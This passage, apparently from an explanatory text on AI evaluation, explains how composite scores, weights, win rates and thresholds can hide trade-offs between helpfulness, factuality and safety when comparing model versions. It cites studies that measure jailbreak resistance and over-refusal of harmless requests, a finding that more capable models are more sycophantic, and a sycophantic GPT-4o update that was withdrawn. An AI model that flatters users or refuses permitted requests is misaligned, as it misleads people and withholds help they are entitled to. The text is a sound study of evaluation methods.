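Many of the releases of 2025 and 2026 gained on one measure and lost on another. A composite score turns such a mixed result into one number, usually a weighted average. As an invented example, take a developer that has version A in use and is considering version B. It scores both out of 100 for helpfulness, for factuality (the share of answers without a factual error) and for safety (the share of answers to risky prompts that keep to its policy):

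| | Version A | Version B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 70 | 78 | +8 |
| Factuality | 91 | 86 | −5 |
| Safety | 97 | 95 | −2 |
| Average, equal weights | 86.0 | 86.3 | +0.3 |
| Average, factuality counted twice | 87.25 | 86.25 | −1.0 |

From version A to version B, the share of answers with a factual error rises from 9% to 14%, and the unsafe-response rate rises from 3% to 5%. With equal weights, the composite score still goes up from 86.0 to 86.3, so someone who sees only the score will probably assume that little has changed. If factuality counts twice, A scores higher than B.

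### Compensation and weights

In a weighted average, a gain on one measure can make up for a loss on any other. With weights $w_H$, $w_F$ and $w_S$ for the three measures, B scores higher than A when

$$8w_H > 5w_F + 2w_S.$$

With equal weights, the 8 points gained in helpfulness outweigh the 7 points lost elsewhere. An average doesn't limit how much a gain on one measure can offset a loss on another. A version with perfect helpfulness, A's factuality and a safety score of 68 would also average 86.3, even though almost a third of its answers to risky prompts would be unsafe.

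Equal weights treat one extra factual error per 100 answers as exactly as bad as the loss of one point of helpfulness. Few developers could justify that trade-off. If helpfulness and safety keep equal weights, A overtakes B once factuality's share of the total weight rises from 33.3% to more than 37.5%. Across all possible sets of weights, A wins with 51% and B with 49%, so a developer who chooses the weights after seeing the scores can get either result.

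An evaluator could instead multiply the scores, as OpenAI does in its safe-completion reward. For A and B, however, the result depends on whether the evaluator multiplies success rates or failure rates. The product of the three success rates is higher for B (0.637 against 0.618), but the product of the three failure rates is about half as large for A as for B, which favours A. The same fall in factuality, from 91% to 86%, is a relative change of about 5% in the success rate but 56% in the error rate, which rises from 9% to 14%.

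### The effect of rescaling

Measures often come in different units, such as a rating from 1 to 7 for helpfulness and a percentage for hallucination. An evaluator has to convert them to a common scale before averaging, and the choice of conversion affects how much each measure counts in the composite score, just as the weights do.

One common method gives 0 to the lowest score in the comparison and 100 to the highest. Suppose the developer's versions range from 50 to 90 for helpfulness, from 80 to 95 for factuality and from 90 to 100 for safety:

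| Rescaled score | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 50.0 | 70.0 |
| Factuality | 73.3 | 40.0 |
| Safety | 70.0 | 50.0 |
| Average, equal weights | 64.4 | 53.3 |

A now leads by 11 points with equal weights. The factuality scores covered a narrow range, so stretching them to 100 makes each original point count 2.7 times as much as a point of helpfulness.

The ranges also depend on which versions the evaluator includes. If the developer adds an old version that scored 50 for helpfulness, 40 for factuality and 50 for safety, the ranges for factuality and safety widen and B leads again, by 81.2 to 78.9, even though nobody has changed or retested A or B.

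Keeping the original scores avoids this problem but leaves others. Zhang and Hardt (2024) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* that tests with a wide spread of scores can dominate an average. They add that if progress is easier on one test than on another, an average rewards developers most for working on the easier one.

### Rare harms in a single rating

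A win rate is also a composite, even though nobody sets its weights. Each prompt counts once, so the weights come from the mix of prompts. Suppose raters prefer B to A on 57% of harmless prompts. Suppose also that 1% of the prompts are harmful requests and that B loses all of those comparisons because it complies. Its overall win rate is then

$$0.99 \times 57\% + 0.01 \times 0\% = 56.4\%.$$

On a leaderboard's points scale, B's lead falls from about 49 points to 45. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error of the win rate is about half a percentage point, so a drop of this size could easily be chance. But about 100 of those comparisons use harmful prompts, and looking at them separately would show that B lost every one. B would lose overall only if more than 12% of the prompts were harmful.

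Raters could also vote the other way. On a public leaderboard, the person who typed a harmful request may well prefer the version that complied. If B won all those comparisons instead, its overall win rate would be 57.4%, which would still give almost no sign of the harm.

A separate safety score can hide failures in the same way, because it usually averages several kinds of harm. Contreras (2025), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, tested commercial models in ten areas, with 25 prompts in each. The models' averages ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%. Across the models, the average was 95.7% for misinformation but 24.3% for privacy and impersonation. A model that passed every prompt in nine areas and failed every prompt in the tenth would average 90%, more than any of the 20 models.

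The differences between areas may partly reflect how hard the prompts were. The paper's sample prompts on misinformation mostly ask whether a familiar myth is true, which a model can easily answer safely. Each area also has only 25 prompts, so one answer changes a model's score for that area by 4 points. Contreras works for Aymara, whose product generated the prompts and graded the answers.

### When a third model changes the order

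Some evaluators avoid the problem of scales by using only the order of the models on each test. HELM, a large suite of language-model tests, has ranked models by how often each one beats the others. For $m$ models and $n$ tests, the average win rate of model $i$ is

$$\bar{w}_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} I(r_{ik} < r_{jk}),$$

where $r_{ik}$ is the rank of model $i$ on test $k$, and $I$ is 1 if model $i$ ranks above model $j$ and 0 otherwise.

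If A and B are the only versions, A leads because it scores higher on factuality and safety. Suppose we add version C, which scores 74 for helpfulness, 80 for factuality and 90 for safety, and version D, which scores 75, 81 and 91. Both new versions fall between A and B on helpfulness and below A and B on factuality and safety.

| Comparisons won | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
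| Factuality | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Safety | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Total | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

B is now ahead, although A still beats it on two of the three measures. This is somewhat reasonable, since the two versions between them on helpfulness suggest that the gap there is large. But a developer that wanted B to win could cheaply fine-tune as many in-between versions as it liked.

Adding a single model can change how the others rank. In an example from Zhang and Hardt with nine tests, two of three models are tied at 10 wins each. A fourth model is then added, which loses to one of them on all nine tests but beats the other on three. The model that beat it on every test now leads by 19 wins to 16 (the paper prints 17), though the original three models keep their order on every test.

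The same thing happens with real results. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, examined HELM's results on MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. They ranked models by accuracy, speed and answer length, then averaged the ranks, which gives the same order as average win rates. Among 15 models tested on high-school world history, Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. The researchers then added a Llama 2 model that was less accurate than all 15 but faster than Claude 3 Opus. GPT-3.5 rose to fourth and Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

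### What Arrow's theorem implies

No better rule can remove the problem in every case. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules that combine several voters' rankings of three or more candidates into one. He proved that no such rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent overall ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If every voter ranks A above B, so does the overall ranking.
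- No single voter always decides the result.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each voter ranks those two.

For language models, the tests or measures are the voters and the models are the candidates. Ranking by average win rate violates the last condition, as the example with C and D showed.

An evaluator could instead compare models two at a time and prefer the one that does better on most measures. That satisfies the last condition, but the preferences can form a circle. On MMLU's formal logic questions, Gordienko and colleagues found that GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. They found circles in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects, but they searched many combinations of three measures, so a typical combination may produce far fewer.

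Choosing the model that wins on the most measures also ignores the size of each difference. GPT-4 was right 65% of the time and GPT-3.5 only 40%, but GPT-3.5 won their comparison because it was 0.08 seconds faster and its answers were slightly shorter.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a choice between only two versions, where a majority of measures can't produce a circle. It also doesn't apply to averages of the scores themselves. Zhang and Hardt call benchmarks that use such averages cardinal and those that use only ranks ordinal. Adding C and D leaves the equally weighted averages of A and B at 86.0 and 86.3, provided the evaluator doesn't rescale the scores. The evaluator still has to decide how many points of helpfulness are worth a point of factuality.

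The theorem also concerns rules that must work for every possible combination of rankings, and real measures may produce only some of them. Gordienko and colleagues identify several patterns in which a majority of measures always gives a consistent order. In one, an evaluator can arrange the models along a line so that each measure ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. For example, versions might run from the most cautious to the most forthcoming, with the best safety score at the cautious end, the best helpfulness score at the other end and the best factuality score somewhere between. In HELM's MMLU results, this pattern held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures the researchers tried.

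### Varied tests and unstable rankings

Zhang and Hardt also measured how far the rankings in 18 existing benchmarks could shift after a change that ought to be irrelevant. Eleven of the benchmarks rank by win rate, and the other seven rank by average score.

In more than half of the win-rate benchmarks, adding weaker models to the best fifth could move one of the top models by at least half the length of the ranking. For the averages, the simulated change was to replace some of a test's correct answers with random ones, which shrinks the gaps between models on that test but keeps their order. This could reverse the order of 54% of all pairs of models on OpenLLM, a varied set of tests, and 12% on SuperGLUE, whose tests mostly rank models similarly. The more differently a benchmark's tests ranked the models, the more its overall ranking could change, with a correlation of 0.96 for the averages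 and 0.61 for the win rates.

These are worst cases, found by a program that searched for the most disruptive changes and could wipe out nearly all of a test. Whether the changes to the averages are irrelevant is also debatable, because adding random answers to a test affects the ranking in the same way as lowering the test's weight. If random marks replaced more than an eighth of the helpfulness marks in the invented example, B's lead on helpfulness would fall from 8 points to less than 7, and A would have the higher average.

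The result for averages therefore mainly concerns the weights, which matter most when the tests disagree. So a composite of helpfulness, factuality and safety is least stable when fine-tuning has moved the three scores in different directions.

### aiXamine

In *aiXamine*, a study from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) tested how much the weights in a composite score matter. They ran 46 tests on 121 models and grouped the results into nine scores. Four cover hallucination, code security, over-refusal and the handling of harmful requests. Three cover resistance to jailbreaks, misleading changes to a prompt and unfamiliar writing styles, and the last two cover privacy and fairness. The overall score is the plain average of the nine. All the tests were in English, and commercial models had their providers' filters switched on. None of the nine scores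 measures how useful an answer is, beyond whether the model refuses and whether its facts and code are sound.

The over-refusal score is higher when a model refuses fewer harmless requests. Across the models, it correlated at −0.39 with resistance to jailbreaks (95% interval −0.54 to −0.20), so models that resisted jailbreaks better tended to refuse more harmless requests. The researchers call this a "safety tax". But the correlation accounts for only about 15% of the variation, and the models come from different companies and differ in much more than their safety training.

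The results for successive models from the same company are mixed. The paper's tables list two of the models below as GPT-5 and Claude-4.5, but its appendix identifies them as the smaller GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to jailbreaks | 51.4 | 90.2 | 70.5 | 98.5 |
| Over-refusal (higher is better) | 94.4 | 87.9 | 67.2 | 82.3 |
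| Hallucination (higher is better) | 77.5 | 83.9 | 74.9 | 80.8 |
| Privacy | 91.1 | 69.4 | 80.8 | 78.7 |
| Overall, all nine scores | 78.0 | 81.8 | 75.1 | 80.0 |

GPT-5 mini resisted jailbreaks much better than GPT-4o but also refused more harmless requests, as the correlation would suggest. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved on both measures, so the safety tax can be avoided.

The OpenAI pair is also a real case of compensation. GPT-5 mini's overall score was 3.8 points higher than GPT-4o's, although its privacy score was almost 22 points lower. The gain came from jailbreak resistance. The average of the other eight scores was 81.3 for GPT-4o and 80.8 for GPT-5 mini. A buyer whose users never attempt jailbreaks but often enter personal data might reasonably prefer GPT-4o, despite its lower overall score.

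Deniz and colleagues tested the effect of weights by defining six sets, including ones for healthcare, coding and customer service, and re-ranking the 15 best models under each. Four models came first under at least one set. GPT-4o moved the most, from 1st with the research weights to 14th with the coding weights. On average, switching from one set to another reversed the order of 27% of model pairs.

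The researchers also tried 10,000 random sets of weights on all the models. These reversed the order of only about 11% of pairs compared with the equal average. One of the top four models on the equal average came first in 82% of the trials, though eight different models came first at least once. The overall score therefore separates strong models from weak ones fairly well, but is much less reliable for models that are close together. The 15 best models were within 7 points of one another on the equal average, and two versions of one model will often be closer than that.

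### The case for one number

Despite these problems, a developer usually has to deploy one version as the default, which requires ranking them. A developer who keeps A without calculating a composite has still decided that 8 points of helpfulness are worth less than 5 points of factuality and 2 of safety. Writing the weights down lets colleagues criticise them and reuse them for the next version. A composite also helps when a developer is choosing among hundreds of checkpoints, which are too many to discuss individually.

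Reporting many measures also makes selective reporting easier. Suppose A and B are equally good and the developer runs 20 independent tests with the usual 5% threshold for significance. At least one test has a 40% chance of showing a significant improvement for B by luck, and the developer can put that result in the announcement. A composite prevents this if the developer fixes the tests and weights in advance. Otherwise, the developer can choose the weights selectively, and almost half of all possible sets of weights favour B.

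Averaging can also reveal small improvements that individual tests miss. If each score in the invented example has an independent standard error of 2 points, the difference between two versions has a standard error of 2.8 points on a single measure and 1.6 on the average of three. If B were 4 points better on every measure, none of the three results would be convincing alone, but the average would be. B's actual average lead is only 0.3 points, because large changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out, and a lead that size is far too small to distinguish from chance.

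Another argument for a composite score is that the measures may mostly reflect the same thing. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models. This combination accounted for 71% of the variation, and they used it as a measure of general capability. Epoch AI, a research organisation, similarly combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

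Ren and colleagues compared general capability with tests that developers often present as measures of safety or alignment. They used rank correlations and arranged most scores so that higher meant safer:

| Test | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench, helpfulness graded by a model | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks, three kinds of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
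| Avoiding sycophancy | −0.67 |

The capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. By that standard, TruthfulQA and the two preference measures behave much like additional capability tests. The researchers use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a general gain in capability as progress on safety. A developer could do this by training a larger model and publishing its TruthfulQA score.

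These correlations support using a single score for some purposes. A buyer comparing a very weak model with a very strong one can expect the strong one to be both more helpful and better at avoiding common myths. The correlations don't support including safety in that score. More capable models were more sycophantic. They were also somewhat worse at resisting jailbreaks, although a correlation that weak is uncertain with only 26 models. An average that includes sycophancy and jailbreak resistance can rise with capability while both get worse.

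Hallucination fits this pattern only partly. The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA doesn't test whether a model abstains when it can't answer correctly. Ren and colleagues did examine the related property of calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. One measure of calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy. A more accurate model therefore isn't necessarily better at identifying the questions it can't answer, as the AA-Omniscience results also suggest.

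### Whether the correlations hold between versions

The general-capability argument relies on comparisons between very different models. *Safetywashing* compares chat models ranging from one with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, which is hundreds of times larger. Versions of one model share their pretraining and usually differ much less in capability, so a critic can reply that their other differences are the ones that matter.

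A simple model shows why the range is important. Let the score of version $v$ on measure $k$ be

$$x_{vk} = g_v + u_{vk},$$

where $g_v$ is general capability and $u_{vk}$ is everything specific to that measure. If the specific parts are independent and equally variable, the correlation between any two measures is

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_u^2}.$$

Suppose each measure reflects general capability plus a part specific to that measure. If general capability has a standard deviation of 10 points across a varied group of models and each specific part has a standard deviation of 4, the correlation between two measures is 0.86, so one predicts the other well. If the standard deviation of general capability is only 1 point among versions of the same model, the correlation falls to 0.06. It can be negative if training for one measure harms another.

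Ren and colleagues describe a real measure that changes its meaning in this way. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's stated probability and what turns out to be true. For a model that is right with probability $p$ whenever its stated confidence is $c$, it equals

$$(c-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The Brier score adds calibration error to a term that depends only on how often the model is right. A model that is right 80% of the time with 80% confidence scores 0.16. One that is right 60% of the time with 60% confidence scores 0.24, which is worse, although both are perfectly calibrated. If fine-tuning raises the second model's confidence to 80% but leaves its accuracy at 60%, its score rises to 0.28, and the whole increase comes from worse calibration. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. It can measure calibration well between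 two versions with equal accuracy.

Fine-tuning experiments give the critic's reply some support. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to be warmer, factual error rates rose, but most scores for general knowledge and mathematics changed little. In *Safetywashing*, calibration error was on average 11.5% higher for chat models than for base models, which have had only pretraining. An index of general capability could easily fail to reflect either change.

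But the reply holds only if fine-tuning leaves general ability roughly unchanged, which isn't always true. Deniz and colleagues compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the output of its reasoning model R1. The fine-tuned version scored lower on all nine measures, and its overall score was 50.9, against 72.8 for the original. Its score for resistance to misleading changes in a prompt fell from 56.9 to 2.6. The researchers attribute this drop to training only on the stronger model's answers, without correcting the smaller model's own. Their limit of 2,048 tokens per answer may also have cut off some of the fine-tuned version's reasoning before it reached a conclusion.

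In that case a composite was enough to identify the better version for these tests. If higher scores are better on every measure, a version that scores lower on all of them has a lower weighted average whatever positive weights the evaluator chooses. A and B are harder to compare because each is better at something, and the 0.3-point difference between their averages comes almost entirely from the choice of weights.

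## How to choose between versions when the measures disagree

A developer must decide whether to replace version A with version B, which scores 8 points higher on helpfulness, 5 lower on factuality and 2 lower on safety. Before weighing these differences, the developer should check whether they would appear again in a second round of testing.

### How far safety scores vary by chance

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much a safety score can change when nothing important about the model has changed. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, after removing any safety-related questions. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which affect details such as the order of the training examples, and saved a checkpoint after each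 of five passes over the data. A follow-up experiment brought the total to 150 checkpoints. They gave each checkpoint the 440 unsafe requests in a benchmark called SORRY-Bench, and an automatic judge recorded the share of requests the checkpoint fulfilled.

In the most extreme case, a Llama model trained on Dolly for four passes fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another, with the same data and settings. A 9-point gap on 440 prompts would be highly significant in an ordinary significance test, so a researcher who ran each method once could easily credit a new method with an improvement that came from the seed.

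Some of the variation came from the testing. A model picks each piece of text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. When Fraser and colleagues ran the benchmark five times on the same checkpoint at a temperature of 0.7, the scores differed each time, generally by more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. In one example, a model criticised a user for a racist request on one attempt and wrote racist abuse on another.

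The main finding still held with both models and both datasets. Fine-tuning clearly raised the share of unsafe requests fulfilled, and further passes raised it more or left it high. In the follow-up experiment, the researchers trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, and harmfulness rose far less. The content of the new answers therefore seems to matter more than the fine-tuning process itself. These results come from small models and one English benchmark.

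How many training runs a developer needs depends on the decision. To find out whether a new training method is safer, the developer has to repeat the training with several seeds. To choose between two finished checkpoints, the developer only needs to test those two thoroughly, because users will get one particular checkpoint, including whatever effect the seed had on it.

Fraser and colleagues also recommend testing safety at every setting that users can choose. OpenAI tested more narrowly for its August 2026 update of ChatGPT, running the safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, which covers most use, and the tests of dangerous capabilities at the highest.

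### Comparing versions at the same level of skill

Some differences are repeatable but misleading. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on five datasets with various LoRA settings and tested them on 1,840 unsafe prompts from four collections. One dataset, ARC, consists of multiple-choice science questions with one-letter answers. Models trained on it often answered unsafe requests with a single letter too.

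A reply of "C" to someone who wants help with a crime is useless but harmless, but Llama Guard 3, the automatic judge, labelled many of these replies unsafe. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of answers labelled harmful rose from 27.0% before training on ARC to 48.7% after it. A developer who saw only those figures would conclude that the model had become much more dangerous, when its answers had largely stopped making sense. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity next to every safety score to catch incoherent answers. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to another language model.

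The choice of benchmark and judge also affected the results. After training on school mathematics problems, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of harmful prompts from BeaverTails. As the smallest Llama model was trained on Alpaca, Llama Guard flagged fewer of its answers as harmful, while SORRY-Bench's own judge classified more of them as complying with the request.

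Training length is another arbitrary choice. Harmfulness mostly rose during the first two passes through the training data and then fell, while accuracy on the training task kept rising, so researchers who stop at different points can report opposite effects. Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that evaluators should first fix a capability goal, then choose each method's settings by accuracy on the fine-tuning task, as a developer would, and compare safety with those settings.

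They applied this to SafeLoRA, a variant of LoRA. If the changes LoRA makes to a model's weights stray too far from the direction of its original safety training, SafeLoRA adjusts them to follow that direction. Each cell below gives accuracy on the task, then the share of harmful answers:

| Model and task | LoRA, most accurate checkpoint | SafeLoRA, most accurate checkpoint | SafeLoRA, safest checkpoint |
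|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, mathematics | 68.5% / 6.9% | 67.8% / 3.2% | 49.7% / 2.5% |
| Llama 8B, science | 74.1% / 3.6% | 69.9% / 6.7% | 67.7% / 3.3% |
| Qwen 4B, mathematics | 72.8% / 8.5% | 79.1% / 6.9% | 78.1% / 6.6% |

On mathematics, the safest SafeLoRA checkpoint of the Llama model improves little on the original model's score of 45.9%. Comparing the most accurate checkpoints is fairer, and there SafeLoRA more than halves the harmful answers while lowering accuracy by less than a point. On science, however, SafeLoRA is worse on both measures. The figures for the safest checkpoints are also somewhat too favourable, because the researchers picked the best of about 20 using the same scores they report.

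A developer can apply the same idea to versions A and B. Before deciding whether 8 points of helpfulness are worth the extra errors, the developer can try to train a version that matches B's helpfulness score of 78 but makes fewer errors.

### Paired tests and multiple comparisons

If both versions answer the same prompts, a paired test can detect smaller differences. Suppose A and B answer the same 200 factual questions, and A gets 18 wrong while B gets 28 wrong (the 9% and 14% from the example). Treated as separate samples, these results differ by 5 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.2 points, so the difference could be chance.

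Now suppose that 14 of the questions defeated both versions. Those questions can't help to tell the versions apart. McNemar's test, the usual paired test for right and wrong answers, counts only the questions on which the versions differ. There are $a = 4$ that only A got wrong and $b = 14$ that only B got wrong:

$$z = \frac{b-a}{\sqrt{a+b}} = \frac{14-4}{\sqrt{18}} \approx 2.4.$$

If the versions were equally accurate, 18 such questions would split at least this unevenly only about 3% of the time. The paired test therefore gives good evidence, from the same 200 questions, that B makes more errors. Asking each question several times reduces the noise from random generation, but it doesn't replace a wider range of questions.

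Testing many measures at once makes false alarms more likely. With 11 independent safety categories, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 43%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a category counts as different only if its p-value is below 0.45%. This stricter threshold also makes real regressions easier to miss. A safety team may do better to keep the 5% level as a warning and retest the flagged categories on fresh prompts.

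### Non-inferiority margins

A test can find no significant difference simply because it is too small. Medical researchers face this problem when they want to show that a new drug is not much worse than an established one, and they use non-inferiority tests. The developer of a language model can do the same. It chooses a margin $\Delta$, the largest rise in the error rate it would accept, and releases the new version only if the data rule out a larger rise:

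$$(e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}) + 1.645 \cdot SE < \Delta.$$

Here $e$ is an error rate and $SE$ is the standard error of the difference. The factor 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided 5% level, so a version whose error rate has risen by exactly $\Delta$ has a 5% chance of passing.

Small margins need large tests. Suppose the old version has a 9% error rate, the new one is in fact no worse, and the developer wants an 80% chance (80% power) of confirming that the rate hasn't risen by a full point. If each version answers a separate set of prompts, the number of prompts per version is

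$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \cdot 2 \cdot 0.09 \cdot 0.91}{0.01^2} \approx 10{,}100.$$

The 0.842 comes from the 80% power. With 50 prompts per version and the same conditions otherwise, the smallest margin the developer could use is about 14 points. So when a developer reports that two versions are comparable because no difference was significant, readers need to know how many prompts were in the test.

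Pairing, where the versions answer the same prompts, reduces the number of prompts needed to about 3,700 if their results differ on only 6% of them. Requiring a version to pass on several measures increases the number. A version that is no worse on any of three measures has an 80% chance of passing each test, but only a 51% chance of passing all three if the tests are independent. Raising that to 80% takes nearly 16,000 unpaired prompts for the measure with the 9% error rate. More prompts can't correct a judge's bias towards one version's style of answer.

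Choosing the margin is a value judgement. If each release is allowed to be up to 1 point worse than the last, five releases can lose almost 5 points in total without failing a test. A developer can prevent this by comparing each new version with a fixed reference as well as with its predecessor.

If the measured scores are accurate, version B clearly fails such a test, because its factual error rate is 5 points higher than A's. The developer then has to decide whether the gain in helpfulness justifies the additional errors.

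### Discarding dominated versions

The least controversial rule is to discard every Pareto-dominated version, meaning one that is worse than some alternative on at least one measure and better on none. For example, B scores 78 for helpfulness, 86 for factuality and 95 for safety, so it dominates a version that scores 77, 86 and 94. Nobody who trusts the measures has a reason to release the dominated version. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so both remain.

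The rule rarely settles the choice when there are many measures. Deniz and colleagues list nine scores for each of their 20 best models. Only one, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, is dominated by another, while each of the other 19 beats any given rival on at least one score.

Some of those advantages are tiny. Qwen3.5-122B scores higher than Qwen3.5-35B on eight of the nine measures and lower on the ninth by 0.1 points, 85.4 against 85.5. A developer can ignore differences smaller than a margin chosen in advance, which would eliminate Qwen3.5-35B.

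### Minimum thresholds

A threshold is the lowest acceptable score on a measure. A version that scores below it can't be released, however well it does on other measures. If the minimum for factuality is 88, version A passes and version B fails, but if the minimum is 85, both pass and the developer needs another rule to choose between them.

Thresholds prevent a high score on one measure from making up for a low score on another, as it can in an average, but they give too much weight to small differences near the cut-off. A version at 87.9 fails and one at 88.0 passes, although nobody could notice the difference in use. If the developer measured B's 86 on only 200 prompts, its standard error is about 2.5 points, so B could have fallen below the minimum by chance. Requiring the whole confidence interval to lie above the minimum makes lucky passes less likely but also rejects some good versions.

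A threshold on one measure can also lead to worse results on another. Among the 20 models, the one listed as Claude-3.5 has the best score for handling harmful requests (99.3) and the worst for over-refusal (67.2). A minimum for safety therefore needs a limit on over-refusal as well.

The developer also has to decide whether to apply a threshold to the average score or to each category. In Deniz and colleagues' jailbreak tests, the gap between a model's best and worst categories averaged 47 points. A model can pass a threshold for average resistance to jailbreaks and still have almost no resistance to one kind.

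A higher capability score can make a model harder to release, because some safety thresholds apply to what a model is able to do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) explains that Astra reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity because, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI therefore needed stronger safeguards before it could release the model.

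### A fixed order of priority

A developer can instead rank the measures by importance, choose the version that does best on the most important one, and use the next measure only to break ties. The developer would then choose A if safety or factuality comes first and B if helpfulness does.

Comparing versions on safety first, and on other measures only to break a tie, requires no weights and prevents a large gain in helpfulness from offsetting a loss of safety. Applied strictly, though, this rule lets a trivial advantage in safety decide the choice. A version that scores 97.1 for safety and 40 for helpfulness would beat version A, which scores 97.0 and 70.

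The obvious repair is to treat small differences as ties, but that can produce a circle. Suppose safety comes first and a gap of 1 point or less counts as a tie:

| | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Version P | 95.0 | 80 |
| Version Q | 95.8 | 75 |
| Version R | 96.6 | 70 |

P beats Q because their safety scores tie and P is more helpful. Q beats R for the same reason. But R beats P because it leads by 1.6 points on safety. The developer can avoid this cycle by keeping every version within 1 point of the safest, here Q and R, and then choosing the more helpful one, Q. The choice then depends on which versions are compared. Without R, the developer would choose P.

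### Explicit costs

Most people would accept some extra errors for a large enough gain in usefulness. A developer can make that tradeoff explicit by deciding how much a point on each measure is worth. Version B, which gains 8 points of helpfulness but loses 5 of factuality and 2 of safety, is better only if the gain is worth more than both losses together.

Points are hard to value, so it helps to turn them into events. Suppose that, of every 1,000 conversations, 500 turn on facts and 5 involve a risky request. Suppose also that the test scores hold in real use, and that each point of helpfulness means 10 more satisfied users per 1,000 conversations. Switching from A to B then produces 80 more satisfied users, 25 more answers with a factual error and 0.1 more unsafe answers. If a satisfied user is worth 1, B is better when

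$$80 > 25\,c_F + 0.1\,c_S,$$

where $c_F$ is the cost of a factual error and $c_S$ the cost of an unsafe answer. If an error cancels out two satisfied users, B is better unless an unsafe answer does as much harm as 300 satisfied users do good. Many people would consider detailed encouragement of suicide far worse than that. If an error cancels out more than 3.2 satisfied users, A is better whatever an unsafe answer costs.

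The calculation is a weighted average in another form, but its weights have a meaning that colleagues can dispute. It extends the penalty scoring that evaluators use for wrong answers to other kinds of harm. Its main weakness is that nobody knows precisely how harmful each kind of failure is. Developers also test on unusually difficult prompts, so the rates in real use may be very different from the scores. In addition, the person who benefits from a response is not always the person it harms. A user who gets a model's help with a fraud may well be satisfied, even though the victim loses money.

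### Different versions for different uses

The number of extra errors B makes also depends on the use. In a medical service where 900 of every 1,000 conversations depend on facts, B makes 45 more factual errors than A, and A becomes the better version once one error outweighs 1.8 satisfied users. In a fiction-writing tool, where perhaps 100 of every 1,000 conversations depend on facts, B makes only 5 more errors. Leaving unsafe answers aside, B is then the better version unless one error outweighs 16 satisfied users. The developer might therefore use A for the medical service and B for the fiction tool.

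OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, written after the company withdrew the update, makes a similar point about personality: "a single default can't capture every preference". By November 2026 OpenAI's range included a separate model for security work, GPT-6 Cyber, which its *Safety* page lists under 5 November.

Each additional version needs its own tests and monitoring, and people don't always use a product for its intended purpose. Someone who has been writing a story with B may ask it about a chest pain. If users choose the version, many may choose the one that flatters them, since people tend to prefer flattering answers. Letting users choose also doesn't protect other people whom an unsafe answer would harm.

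The rules are easier to defend when used together. A developer can discard any version that is worse than another on some measure and better on none, block those that fall below minimum thresholds, and choose among the rest using explicit weights for each kind of error. Most disagreement will then be about where to set the thresholds, which the developer can settle before anyone knows how the new version scores.

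### Separate questions and separate reward models

These rules need separate scores, so evaluators have to ask raters about accuracy, tone and safety separately. This takes longer, but if raters record only which answer they prefer, nobody can later work out how much each of these contributed to the preference.

Two research projects from 2023 applied the same separation to training. For *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) at Meta collected preferences about helpfulness and safety separately and trained a reward model on each. During reinforcement learning, they used the safety reward $R_s$ for prompts marked as potentially risky and for any answer that scored below 0.15 on safety, and the helpfulness reward $R_h$ otherwise:

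$$R = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is risky or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Safety has fixed priority over helpfulness, up to a threshold. An answer can't earn a high reward for helpfulness until it passes the safety check.

*Safe RLHF*, by Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) at Peking University, also asked raters to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The researchers trained a reward model $R$ for helpfulness and a cost model $C$ for harm, and then trained the language model to solve

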